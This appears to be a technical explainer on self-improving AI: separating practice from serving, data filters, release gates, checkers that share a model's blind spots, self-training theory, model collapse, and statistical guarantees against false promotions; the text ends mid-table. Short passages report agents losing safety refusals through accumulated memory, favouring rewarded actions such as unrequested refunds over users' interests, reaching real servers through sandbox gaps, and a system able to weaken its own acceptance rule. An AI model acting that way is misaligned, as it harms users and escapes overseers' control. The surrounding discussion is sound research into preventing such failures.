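# Separating practice from serving: can an AI learn from its own errors without those errors reaching users?

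## Practice, serving and the ways an error can cross between them

Some AI systems make part of their own training material. They attempt tasks, grade the attempts and learn from the results, with little human labelling. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and defines self-improvement as a process in which a model repeatedly enhances its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. The process may include outside components, such as verifiers or teacher models, as long as it runs automatically. Mistakes are a large part of the method, because a system learns little by attempting only what it already does well.

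Developers who want an AI system to learn from its errors without exposing users to them can separate practice from serving. During practice, the system attempts tasks, makes mistakes and learns in a closed environment, where no user depends on its output. During serving, a fixed, approved version answers users. The incumbent is the version now in service, or the best one so far, and a candidate is a changed version that might replace it.

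A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit in a network influences the next. Training gradually adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. In reinforcement learning, the examples are the model's own attempts. A grader gives each attempt a reward, and the adjustment makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A held-out set consists of test items that developers keep out of training, so that the score measures performance on new cases rather than memory of old ones.

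Companies normally freeze a large model's weights once they deploy it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from Transformer, a news site about AI, says that praising a chatbot doesn't change its weights, and that what it seems to remember about a user is stored in a separate database. The explainer considers the freeze good for now. If every conversation changed the weights, hostile users could teach the model to be racist, and well-meaning users could gradually undo its original training.

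### The loop, step by step

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) documents one such system in unusual detail. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, learns to predict what short Lua programs will print. The system's loop has most of the parts that other systems share.

1. Propose a task. The model writes a Lua program based on a section of the language manual.
2. Attempt it. The model predicts four times what the program will print.
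3. Label the attempt. The Lua interpreter runs the program, and the real output becomes the correct answer. This is an external check, because the verdict does not depend on the model in training. Where no interpreter, proof checker or independent person is available, developers fall back on a self-check: the model or a close copy of it supplies the answer or the grade, and training treats this self-generated label as correct.
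4. Filter the data. A program enters the training pool only if the model got it wrong at least once in four tries. The filter here selects for difficulty, since the interpreter has already settled correctness. In most other systems its main job is to throw out wrong answers.
5. Train a candidate. Each round trains a fresh adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the unchanged base model, on the whole pool. The pool grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100.
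6. Test the candidate at the release gate, the review that decides whether it replaces the incumbent. The Lua runs used a simple gate. For the full system Schröder specifies four checks: the candidate must beat the incumbent on held-out tasks by more than chance would explain, lose no more than 5 points on the held-out tests of any earlier release, lose no more than 2 points on general tasks, and give much the same answers on the live server as it gave in testing. A check that nobody ran counts as failed.
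7. Serve it. A pointer marks the release that users get, and promotion moves the pointer.
8. Monitor it. In the robot system that Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, built and measured, one arrangement raises an alarm when performance in service falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.
9. Roll back if necessary. The pointer returns to the release from which the faulty one descended. Ordinary software engineering has the same remedy, and *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026) gives the plain reason for it: the previous version may turn out better than the newest one. With a learned component the return is less certain, as Qin and colleagues note, because the world may have changed since the old version trained.

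The data filter and the release gate are easy to run together, and they do different jobs. The filter judges single examples before training. The gate judges the whole version that comes out. Correct examples do not guarantee a better version. Every label in Schröder's pool came from the interpreter, yet in the third round the new adapters failed on between 14% and 30% of the exam items that their predecessors had answered, while gaining more items elsewhere. (Part of that is noise. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed also reshuffles which items come out right.)

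A good gate cannot make up for a poor filter either. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, trained a model to write small video games and compared two filters on the same number of examples. The strict filter kept only games that launched without an error, and the share of working games on unfamiliar game types rose from 8.8% to 13.6% in one round. The lenient filter only opened the project and quit. It passed 887 of 888 attempts, of which 73 would have passed the strict filter, and training on its selection left the share at 8.6%. A good release gate would refuse the model trained on the lenient filter's selection, but the round of practice would still have gained nothing.

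A gate is more than a formality when someone fixes it in advance. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) calls for an automated test suite that developers declare before they build the feature it protects and that includes every earlier gate's tests. The system therefore does not choose the tests its changes must pass. The gate in *AgentDevel* (2026), however, compares candidate and incumbent case by case on the same development tasks that guided the changes. The held-out set is used only once, after all promotions are over.

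### What can change besides the weights

A system can change even when the model's weights are frozen, because the harness around the model can still change. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) defines a harness as the software and configuration that govern how the model runs. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) splits it into four files, each with its own version history: the standing instructions, the rules that fire at certain points in a task, a memory of lessons, and the tools. A system may also keep a store of facts that it looks up when answering.

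Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, show why checking only a model's weights before deployment is not enough. They let a coding agent collect strategies from its past work for three rounds, without changing the underlying model. With those strategies in its context, the agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. No test of the model without them would have detected the change.

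Each of these parts needs its own gate because the evidence for each is different. Developers can read an edited instruction and compare it with the old one, but a retrained model, as Qin and colleagues put it, "carries no changelog", so they can judge it only by statistics over many trials. For facts that arise in conversation, Schröder's system admits a claim only if every quotation appears word for word in the person's own message and every number and name in the claim occurs in the quoted words. This gate establishes that the person said something, but not that it is true.

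*Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checkers for other agents' work, uses a gate to decide which edits to its harness to keep. Its developers divide the tasks into sets for fitting, validation and final testing. They reject any edit that names a particular task, and keep an edit only if it improves agreement with the official labels on the validation tasks. Over 32 rounds, they kept four edits.

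### Four ways an error reaches users

Sometimes a model learns a wrong label in training and the resulting candidate still passes the gate. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that reaches the correct answer, 45, through a line claiming that 9 × 5 is 50. A filter that compares only final answers keeps the solution, and the model trains on the false line. A gate that also compares only final answers cannot detect the error. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes more generally that these loops pass on bias as efficiently as capability.

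The gate can also fail even when the training data were clean, and one cause is chance. *Statistical Software Engineering with Tuned Variables* (2026) includes a worked case with a score of 84% on 500 test items. For an incumbent with that score, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point lead for the candidate is weak evidence that it is better. Accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent is a false promotion.

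The other cause is a gate that measures the wrong thing, or too little. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports a round of harness edits that raised a digital-avatar agent's accuracy from 82.40 to 92.13 but cut its effectiveness, a separate score, to 84.16. A gate based on accuracy alone would have accepted the edits; a developer looked at both scores and went on to another round. The system could also edit the gate itself. To prevent this, *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robot agents, does not let the updating component weaken its own acceptance rule.

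A third way an error can cross is during serving, when the system learns from what it does for users. Some products learn while they serve, with no check in between, so a mistake can reach users immediately. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with happy customers, so it starts offering refunds nobody requested. When they planted similar histories in the memories of leading 2025 models, several chose the action that had been rewarded before over the real interest of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases. The histories were hand-made, so the figure measures how readily a model follows a bad lesson, not how often bad lessons form.

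The same feedback can happen more slowly when served answers become training data for a later version. A user posts the system's answer on a web page, a later crawl collects the page, and the next candidate trains on it as if an independent source had written it. Yang and colleagues describe pipelines in which models select their training text from such crawls. If the filter then compares the model's answer with the page, the two agree, but this is no evidence that the answer is correct, because the page's answer came from the system itself.

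Finally, the practising system may act directly on the outside world, as has already happened. An agent that practises by running commands can reach a real server through a gap in its environment, and the release gate cannot prevent this because nothing has been released. Schröder relies on the operating system to block such actions. The agent's commands can write only to its own working folders, cannot open the hidden tests or the machine's stored passwords, and have no network access. If the machine lacks this protection, the commands do not run. Schröder still considers a separate container the stronger option.

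### A checker that shares the model's blind spots

How much a data filter helps depends on which errors it misses. Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers in practice, 900 of them right, and two checkers each reject 10% of the right answers. The first checker misses 20% of the wrong answers. The second tends to be wrong where the model is wrong, and it misses 80% of the wrong answers.

| Filter | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of training data that is wrong |
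|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Mostly independent checker | 810 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Checker with shared blind spots | 810 | 80 | 9.0% |

The second checker rejects 90 right answers and barely lowers the share of wrong answers in the data. A filter lowers that share only if it passes a smaller fraction of wrong answers than of right ones, and here the fractions are close, at 80% and 90%. The 80 wrong answers that pass are the model's habitual errors, and a release gate built on the same checker would mark them as correct again.

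Real checkers vary at least this much. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a comparison of two checkers on a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the thousand answers above were checked at those rates, none of the answers accepted by the rule-based checker would be wrong, compared with about 4.3% of those accepted by the language model.

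How to avoid shared blind spots is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same developer, or on the same base architecture, share more errors, which suggests using a checker with a different developer and architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. The two papers use different tasks and measures, but switching providers is not enough on its own to make a check external.

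When a checker only filters training data, rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues held the size of the training set fixed and found that hiding three quarters of the correct programs had no measurable effect on later accuracy, whereas replacing a quarter of the set with wrong programs lowered accuracy by 1.58 points. In reinforcement learning, the checker also determines the rewards, so rejecting a right answer trains the model away from it.

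### The price of waiting

A release gate delays useful corrections as well as harmful ones. Qin and colleagues measured both effects on a simulated two-armed robot that fits a peg into a hole. In each of four training runs, they replaced three candidates with deliberately damaged versions. The gate ran the candidate and the incumbent for 30 fresh episodes each and promoted the candidate if its average reward was within 10% of the incumbent's.

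All twelve damaged versions failed the test, which is unsurprising because the experimenters had chosen damage well above the 10% threshold. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the candidates that had not been deliberately damaged, with rates ranging from zero in two runs to half in another. Nobody established whether the rejected candidates were improvements. The tolerance also allows a candidate 5% worse than the incumbent to pass, and ten such promotions in a row could in principle reduce the reward by 40%.

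Without the gate, the damaged versions went into service and reduced reward by 14.5% on average, usually for about one further round of training. Rollback alone caught nine of the twelve, but only after they had been in use. It missed the other three, all in a single run where the drops stayed within the alarm's 15% band.

Requiring stricter evidence before a change is released makes users wait longer for improvements. In the worked example from *Statistical Software Engineering with Tuned Variables*, one candidate is safe and looks better than the incumbent, but the measurement is too imprecise to show a gain of at least one point, so the gate defers it. If the gain is real, users go without it until someone collects more data. *LLM-Augmented Release Intelligence* (2026) describes a conventional software pipeline that holds every change in a staging area for at least six days before production.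 If the change corrects wrong answers that users are already getting, they keep getting them during that time. Engineers on that pipeline can apply an urgent fix directly to a later branch, but the fix then skips the testing that the wait was meant to allow.

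## Theory: when learning from one's own labels reduces error

Self-training, which fits a model to its own predictions or to those of an earlier model, often yields a model that is more accurate than the one that made the labels. This is surprising because a model computes its labels from the input and its own weights, so the labels can't contain any information about the right answer that wasn't already in the weights. One would expect training on them to leave the model unchanged or make its mistakes more confident. Researchers have worked out several sets of conditions under which self-training can improve accuracy, and most of them depend less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the wrong ones have something in common.

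### Machines taught by their own output

*Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analyses a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern that appears at random. If a teacher supplies the right answers, the machine converges on the best possible detector. If the machine learns from its own output instead, it doesn't converge on that detector, but Scudder calculated that it performs almost as well in any practical case.

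Even unlabelled observations contain evidence about the pattern, because a real pattern recurs and noise doesn't. The machine therefore only has to sort the observations roughly. The remaining shortfall probably comes from this sorting, because the noise that the machine accepts by mistake happens to resemble the pattern.

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, found another source of such evidence in data that offer two views of each example. Their task was to identify the home pages of university courses. The words on a page give one view of it, and the words in links pointing to it give another. Co-training fits one classifier to each view, starting from a few labelled pages. Each classifier then labels the new pages it is most confident about, and both train on the enlarged set.

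Suppose the two views are independent once the true label is fixed, so that among course pages, the words on a page give no further clue to the words in its links. Blum and Mitchell prove that a starting classifier slightly better than chance is then enough to reach any desired accuracy from unlabelled data alone, provided a learner could recover the correct rule from randomly mislabelled examples. The page classifier's mistakes fall randomly across the link texts, so they average out. The proof only requires the rates of missed course pages and wrongly accepted other pages to sum to less than 100%, so the page classifier could miss 60% of course pages and wrongly accept 30% of the others.

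Blum and Mitchell concede that getting so strong a result from unlabelled data makes the independence assumption look less plausible. If the assumption holds, only four ways of dividing the pages fit the data: the correct one, its exact reverse, and the two that put every page in one class. The starting classifier only has to choose among these four.

In a test on one dataset and one task, the method still worked on real pages, where the assumption could hold only approximately. With 12 labelled pages and several hundred unlabelled ones, co-training cut the combined classifier's error from 11.1% to 5.0%, averaged over five splits of the data. Always answering "not a course page" would give an error of 22%. The error of the classifier that used only link words fell only slightly, from 12.4% to 11.6%.

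A checker that shares the model's blind spots breaks the independence condition, and more data won't average its mistakes out.

### A toy recursion

A toy equation shows how such effects build up over several rounds of practice:

next error = r × present error + f

The factor r is the extent to which wrong labels carry over into the next model, and f is the error that every round adds regardless. Neither would stay constant in a real system.

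| Round | r = 0.8, f = 1%, from 10% | r = 1.1, f = 1%, from 10% | r = 0.8, f = 1%, from 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 16.6% | 4.0% |
| Eventually | 5.0% | keeps rising | 5.0% |

When r is below 1, the error approaches f ÷ (1 − r), which is 5% here, whether it starts above or below that value. The same procedure that improves a model with 10% error therefore makes a model with 3% error worse. One good round of practice is weak evidence that the next will help, so a release gate has to test every new candidate. When r is above 1, each round amplifies the previous round's errors, and more practice cannot repair them.

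### When neighbours outvote a wrong label

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound with the same form as the toy equation, so the theorem gives r a meaning. The theorem applies to classifiers, such as a network that sorts photographs, and requires four conditions.

- The starting labels are wrong on less than a third of every class.
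- Similar inputs cluster. Two photographs count as neighbours if small changes, such as cropping or slight distortion, can make them nearly coincide. Any small group of photographs within a class, together with its neighbours in that class, must be more than three times as large as the group alone. Wei and colleagues call this expansion.
- Few inputs lie so close to another class that a small change would carry them across the border.
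- Training fits the labels and also penalises the network for giving different answers to an input and its slightly changed copies.

If 100 of 1,000 cat photographs are labelled "dog" and the expansion factor is 3.5, those 100 and their neighbours number at least 350, so at least 250 of the neighbours are labelled correctly. A network that must give neighbours the same label can't fit both the wrong labels and the right ones. Its training error is lower if it fits the right ones, so it ends up more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

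If c is the expansion factor and μ is the share of inputs near a border, the new error is at most 2/(c − 1) times the old error, plus 2c/(c − 1) times μ. If the labels are wrong on a share a of the worst class, c is capped at 1/a. At c = 3.5 the multiplier is 0.8, as in the toy example, and a μ of about 0.36% accounts for the added 1%. At c = 3 the multiplier reaches 1, so the bound guarantees no improvement. For idealised round clusters with large neighbourhoods, Wei and colleagues obtain c = 6 for groups of up to 16% of a class, which lowers the multiplier to 0.4.

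Expansion also rules out groups of errors that are isolated from correctly labelled examples. If the starting model labels every hairless cat "dog", and pictures of hairless cats resemble only one another, the wrong labels have no correctly labelled neighbours to outweigh them. Training then reinforces the mistake, however small a share of the pictures it affects.

The theorem covers a single round and bounds the error over all classes together, so a second round needs its own check that no class has become too inaccurate. Expansion is also hard to verify, because real training photographs lie too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues instead looked for it in the output of an image generator, which can fill the gaps. The idea of neighbouring inputs also suits photographs better than arithmetic, where changing one digit changes the answer. *Self-Training*, a 2022 survey, describes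 a related guarantee for linear models that also depends on a suitable starting point and enough unlabelled examples.

### What a majority vote can and cannot add

Language models commonly get their self-generated labels by voting. The model answers a question many times, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. Suppose there are two possible answers and 15 independent samples. If the model answers a question rightly 60% of the time, the vote is right 79% of the time. If it answers rightly 40% of the time, the vote is wrong 79% of the time. Training on the vote pushes each question towards the answer the model already favours, and 50% is the tipping point. (When there are many possible wrong answers, a right answer given 30% of the time can still win, as long as no single wrong answer is more common.)

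*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves that a model trained repeatedly on its own majority votes converges on whichever answer had the majority at the start, right or wrong, and that the probability of any other answer shrinks geometrically.

Training a model on its own labels can still raise its accuracy a good deal. Suppose the model answers 70% of the questions in a set correctly 60% of the time, and the other 30% correctly 40% of the time. A single answer is then correct 54% of the time. Once training is complete, the model always answers the first group correctly and the second group incorrectly, so its accuracy is 70%. Its most common answer to each question hasn't changed, so a user could already have reached 70% by taking a majority vote over enough samples. But the model no longer gives the correct answers it sometimes gave to the harder questions.

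The model's agreement with its own votes rises to 100% on both kinds of question, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell whether the model is learning or entrenching its errors. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite evidence of the same divergence in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, in which the scores used to decide whether to accept an update can rise while correctness by an outside measure falls.

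The vote arithmetic treats every question separately, but in training, each adjustment to the weights is based on a whole batch of questions. What the model learns from one question therefore affects its answers to others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this explains why language-model training on majority votes often gains more than sharpening alone would allow. They measured the gradient, the direction in which each question pushes the weights. In batches of ordinary size, a question's own push accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Of 76 questions where the vote was wrong, the batch's combined push still favoured the right answer on 82%.

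Their explanation depends on how pushes add up. If a batch grows a hundredfold, the total of pushes that share a direction also grows a hundredfold, while the total of unrelated pushes grows only tenfold because they partly cancel. Correct labels share a direction, but the errors in the vote did not share one on the five models that Wilson and colleagues tested. On those models, the expected update from votes pointed the same way as the update from true labels, within the margin of error.

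Wilson and colleagues also altered true labels on purpose. Flipping a share e of the labels at random shortens the expected step to 1 − 2e of its original length without changing its direction, so flipping 30% leaves a step 40% as long. Their measurements matched this. When they flipped the same share by a single rule, rejecting the longest right answers and accepting the shortest wrong ones, the step lost its original direction.

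Co-training and the clustering theorem depend on much the same distinction between scattered and shared errors. But the agreement Wilson and colleagues found holds only from step to step, and a full run on true labels still did better than a run on votes. They expect votes to fail on widely held misconceptions, and when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate.

The link between questions can also do damage. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, from the same month, models many questions trained together and finds that a drift common to all of them can happen faster than the sharpening of each. Adding questions slows the sharpening of each but not the common drift, so a larger practice set can be more dangerous than a small one. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem. Both papers could be right if errors start out scattered and acquire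 a common direction during training. A developer would then need to check against outside answers throughout a run, since good early rounds wouldn't rule out a later collapse.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, return to the idea behind co-training and have two separate models learn from each other's majority votes. For a question with two answers, their equations allow one model to correct the other. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and the other 40%. The stronger model's vote over 15 samples is right 95% of the time, and it moves the weaker model toward the right answer faster than the weaker model's vote moves the stronger one away from it. If both learn at the same rate, the equations imply that they settle on the right answer whenever their starting chances of being right sum to more than 100%. The weaker model would have settled on the wrong answer if it had learned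 only from its own votes. If both start below 50% on the same question, the exchange can't help them.

### Judging better than producing

A model can select among its answers by voting, or by grading each one and keeping those it grades well. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the benefit of this self-check with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model is right on 900 of 1,000 answers and a filter keeps 810 right and 20 wrong, accuracy among the kept answers is 97.6% and the gap is 7.6 points. If the filter keeps the same 810 right answers but 80 wrong ones, the gap is 1 point. If it keeps right and wrong answers at equal rates, the gap is zero.

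The next model's gain is at least the gap minus the accuracy lost in training it to reproduce the filtered answers. This method can therefore improve a model only if the model judges answers better than it produces them. People often assume that it does, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one.

The assumption failed on trivia. Song and colleagues gave 3,610 factual questions to four models from one family. The largest, with 72 billion weights, answered 41% correctly, but the gap stayed below one point for every model. A model that doesn't know a fact has little to check its answer against.

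Models with up to 7 billion weights gained nothing from checking their own answers to small sudoku puzzles. This was less expected, because checking a filled grid takes only a few simple comparisons. A task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check. The 72-billion model solved only 9% of the puzzles, but filtering raised its accuracy by 17 points. Larger models generally checked better, but these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes at which self-checking begins to work will have shifted since.

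Song and colleagues swapped checkers between models. A more capable checker widened the gap, and a more capable producer narrowed it because its errors were harder to detect. A checker that was good enough for an early candidate may therefore not be good enough for a later one.

The gap still shrank with repetition, falling almost to zero within two or three rounds on school mathematics problems, at about the same speed for models of all sizes. The models also gave a narrower range of answers, so a large batch of attempts became less likely to include a right one. Song and colleagues suggest that this happens because the self-check fails to recognise rare but correct answers. In two of the models, part of the first round's gain came from learning to put the answer in the required format rather than from better mathematics.

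*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, a theoretical paper from 2025, analyzes filtering with an outside verifier in linear regression, one of the simplest statistical models. In that setting, whether retraining on the filtered data helps depends on how much of it there is, how selective the verifier is, and how biased it is. A verifier with a steady bias lets through the same kind of error every round, and these shared errors don't average out.

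### Losing the rare cases

A model can also deteriorate when none of its individual outputs is wrong. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies a chain in which each model trains on data sampled from the one before. In the resulting "model collapse", rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output varies little and bears little resemblance to the original data.

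Chance alone can eliminate a rare case when each model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose a case makes up one in 1,000 of the original data and the next model trains on 1,000 samples. There is a 37% chance that none of those samples contains the case. If none does, that model never produces it, and no later model in the chain can recover it. Shumailov and colleagues show that, even if every model copies its training data perfectly, the chain eventually produces only one value. The rare case therefore has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing.

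Real models add errors of their own because they can't represent every distribution and their training procedures are imperfect. Shumailov and colleagues prove that when each new bell curve is fitted to samples from the previous one, the spread shrinks to zero while the expected distance from the original data grows without limit.

These results apply to very long chains. With perfect copying and M samples per round, the chance that two randomly drawn items differ falls by only a fraction 1/M each round, so a large dataset keeps most of its variety for many rounds. The early loss of rare cases is a more pressing problem for a practising system, because users with unusual questions would get worse answers while average scores still looked good.

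The best-known response to model collapse is to keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. A rare case that one round fails to sample then remains in the data for the next. An experiment by Shumailov and colleagues also supports keeping the original data. A small language model lost performance over successive generations without the original text, but only a little when each generation also saw a random 10% of it. The runs with original text also trained for twice as long, which may explain part of the difference. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (October 2026) gives a more cautious summary of the later theory, in which stability depends on how good the first model was, what proportion of real data remains, and how the sample size changes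 from round to round.

Keeping the original data preserves variety, but it doesn't correct a wrong self-generated label. It also requires developers to know which data are original, and that becomes difficult once a system's served answers appear in web crawls.

A data filter can also speed up the loss. *Screening Collapse* cites a result that biased sample selection accelerates collapse. To see how, suppose rare cases make up 5% of a model's correct answers, and its filter keeps 90% of the correct answers to common cases but only 60% of those to rare ones. If each new model reproduces the mix it was trained on and no original data is added back, the rare share falls to 3.4% after one round, 2.3% after two and 1.5% after three, even though every answer in the training set is correct.

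## Theory: what a test before release can guarantee

The test before release scores each candidate on a limited set of tasks. Developers want to know the candidate's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over all the tasks that users might bring. The score differs from the true accuracy by luck, depending on which tasks are in the set, so the decision to release is statistical. Several groups have designed release gates with proven limits on false promotions, but stricter limits require more test data and lead to more missed improvements.

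### The greedy gate

The simplest gate promotes a candidate whenever it scores higher than the current version. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this rule greedy acceptance and says that nearly all agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools use it.

Suppose a change alters some answers but makes no difference to true accuracy. Each altered answer is as likely to turn a failure into a success as the reverse, so the candidate comes out ahead about as often as behind. If 400 of 2,000 test tasks turn out differently, the two versions tie 4% of the time, and the greedy gate promotes the worthless change 48% of the time. If 8 of 40 tasks turn out differently, ties are more common, and the gate promotes the change 36% of the time. Enlarging the test set shrinks the typical lead gained by luck without making such a lead less likely.

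ZayxShawn measured the effect on three small language models solving school mathematics problems. In each round, a separate model suggested one edit to the instructions, and the gate tested it on the same 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, the greedy gate accepted an average of 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of those edits brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy over the run, while the largest lost nothing. There were only three runs per model, so the number of needless edits is better established than their effect on accuracy.

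### Counting only the tasks that differ

A better gate runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and ignores those that both pass or both fail, since they don't help tell the two versions apart. A task is a win if only the candidate succeeds and a loss if only the incumbent does. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each remaining task has at most a 50% chance of being a win.

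The paired sign test calculates how often a fair coin would produce at least as many heads as the candidate has wins. The gate promotes the candidate only if this probability is below a threshold the developer set in advance, often 5%. A candidate with 12 wins and 4 losses passes, at 3.8%, but one with 11 wins and 5 losses fails, at 10.5%. If results differ on 400 tasks in a set of 2,000, the candidate needs at least 217 wins to 183 losses, a lead of 1.7 percentage points over the whole set.

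The gate that ZayxShawn proposes, also called PACE, uses the same wins and losses but can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half the stake on the candidate at each task where the outcomes differ. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate promotes the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which eight straight wins are enough to do. Betting on a fair coin makes no profit on average, so a worthless candidate's stake averages at most 1, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. In the runs where the greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 edits, PACE accepted fewer than one on average.

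Betting half the stake suits large gains, because the stake grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the two versions differ. If they differ on 20% of tasks, a candidate whose true gain is below about 5 points will usually fail the test, however many tasks it includes.

### How repeated testing goes wrong

Even if each worthless candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, the chance of a false promotion somewhere in a whole run can be much higher. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false promotions to three sources, including picking the best of several candidates and testing over many rounds. If eight worthless candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 34% of the time, and the gate promotes the luckiest. Twenty rounds with one such candidate each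 give a 64% chance of at least one false promotion. Statisticians can correct for both by dividing the permitted error among all the tests.

That correction doesn't work for the remaining source, which arises when the learner uses earlier candidates' scores to design new ones and tests them on the same tasks. Suppose a learner tries 50 small changes, none of which affects true accuracy, and keeps the roughly 25 that scored slightly higher. Each leads by luck alone, by about 0.8 standard errors on average. If their effects simply add up, a candidate that combines all 25 leads by about 4 standard errors on that test set. A candidate with no true gain that was designed without the test results would do as well only once in about 30,000 attempts. The combined candidate's true gain is still zero, as a fresh test set would show.

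Data analysts have the same problem when they repeatedly use one held-out set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, a procedure that makes a held-out set reusable by limiting what the analyst learns from it. When the analyst asks for a figure, such as a model's accuracy, the procedure computes it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two figures roughly agree, the analyst gets the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the held-out figure with random noise added, and the answer counts against a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering.

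The analyst can thus find out that a result was a fluke without learning enough about particular held-out items to fit them. But according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, the number of bad hypotheses that a reusable held-out set can handle grows only with the square of its size.

### An error budget for every possible history

Sun and colleagues restrict the feedback further. In their method, REUSE, the learner can use separate development data freely, but the only feedback it receives from the test set is which candidate the gate promoted, if any.

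Even these decisions reveal something about the test tasks, and a learner could exploit them over many rounds. REUSE accounts for this by counting every sequence of decisions the learner might have received. Once the learner's random choices and development data are fixed, each sequence determines the incumbent and the set of candidates, whatever the test set contains. The sign test is therefore valid for each of these hypothetical comparisons, and the actual comparison is one of them. If the gate divides its permitted error among all the comparisons, the overall limit holds whichever sequence occurs.

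Suppose the gate has made p promotions before round t and sees K candidates per round. The promotions could have fallen in C(t − 1, p) different sets of rounds, where C counts the ways of choosing p rounds from t − 1, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. Each new candidate gets an error budget of

α · w · v / (C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)), where w = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)).

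Here α is the permitted chance of any false promotion in the whole run. The values of w over all rounds and the values of v over all possible numbers of promotions each add up to 1, so the total never exceeds α, however long the run lasts. With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every promoted version is truly better than the one it replaced.

A smaller budget means that the candidate needs a larger gain. For large test sets, the smallest gain that the gate can reliably detect is approximately

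√(2d · ln(2/budget) / n),

where n is the number of test tasks and d is the share of tasks on which the versions differ. (The 2 inside the logarithm is there because the sign test uses half of each budget. The other half goes on estimating how large the gain is.) The table takes α = 0.05 and d = 0.2.

| Stage of the run | Candidates per round | Test tasks | Error budget | Smallest detectable gain |
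|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 1 in 80 | 3.2 points |
| Round 10, after two promotions | 1 | 2,000 | about 1 in 950,000 | 5.4 points |
| Round 10, after two promotions | 8 | 2,000 | about 1 in 490 million | 6.4 points |
| Round 10, after two promotions | 1 | 10,000 | about 1 in 950,000 | 2.4 points |

If results differ on 400 tasks, a gain of 3.2 points is 232 wins to 168 losses, and 5.4 points is 254 to 146. The approximation is somewhat strict, since the exact test would pass a candidate with 226 wins in round 1. The required gain rises over the rounds, but easy improvements tend to come early, so the gate requires its largest gains when the learner is least likely to produce them. Detecting a one-point gain in round 10 would take about 58,000 test tasks.

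No gate that compares a standardised lead with a preset threshold can avoid this trend altogether. Sun and colleagues prove this by constructing a learner that attaches a useless random variation to each real improvement. The learner uses the gate's accept or reject decisions to find which variations happen to suit the test set, then submits a candidate that adds those variations together and contains no real improvement. This candidate passes unless the threshold rises fast enough with the number of promotions. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't directly cover every gate for pass-or-fail tasks.

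### What the REUSE experiment found

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies types of forest from map data. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings. Every gate ran 30 times with different random seeds at each of two test-set sizes. To find out which promotions were false, they measured each one on 50,000 further examples that no gate or learner had used. These are the results with 2,000 test examples:

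| Gate | Promotions in 30 runs | False promotions | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, editing one of the four best versions so far | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.7 points |
| Greedy, editing the incumbent | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.0 points |
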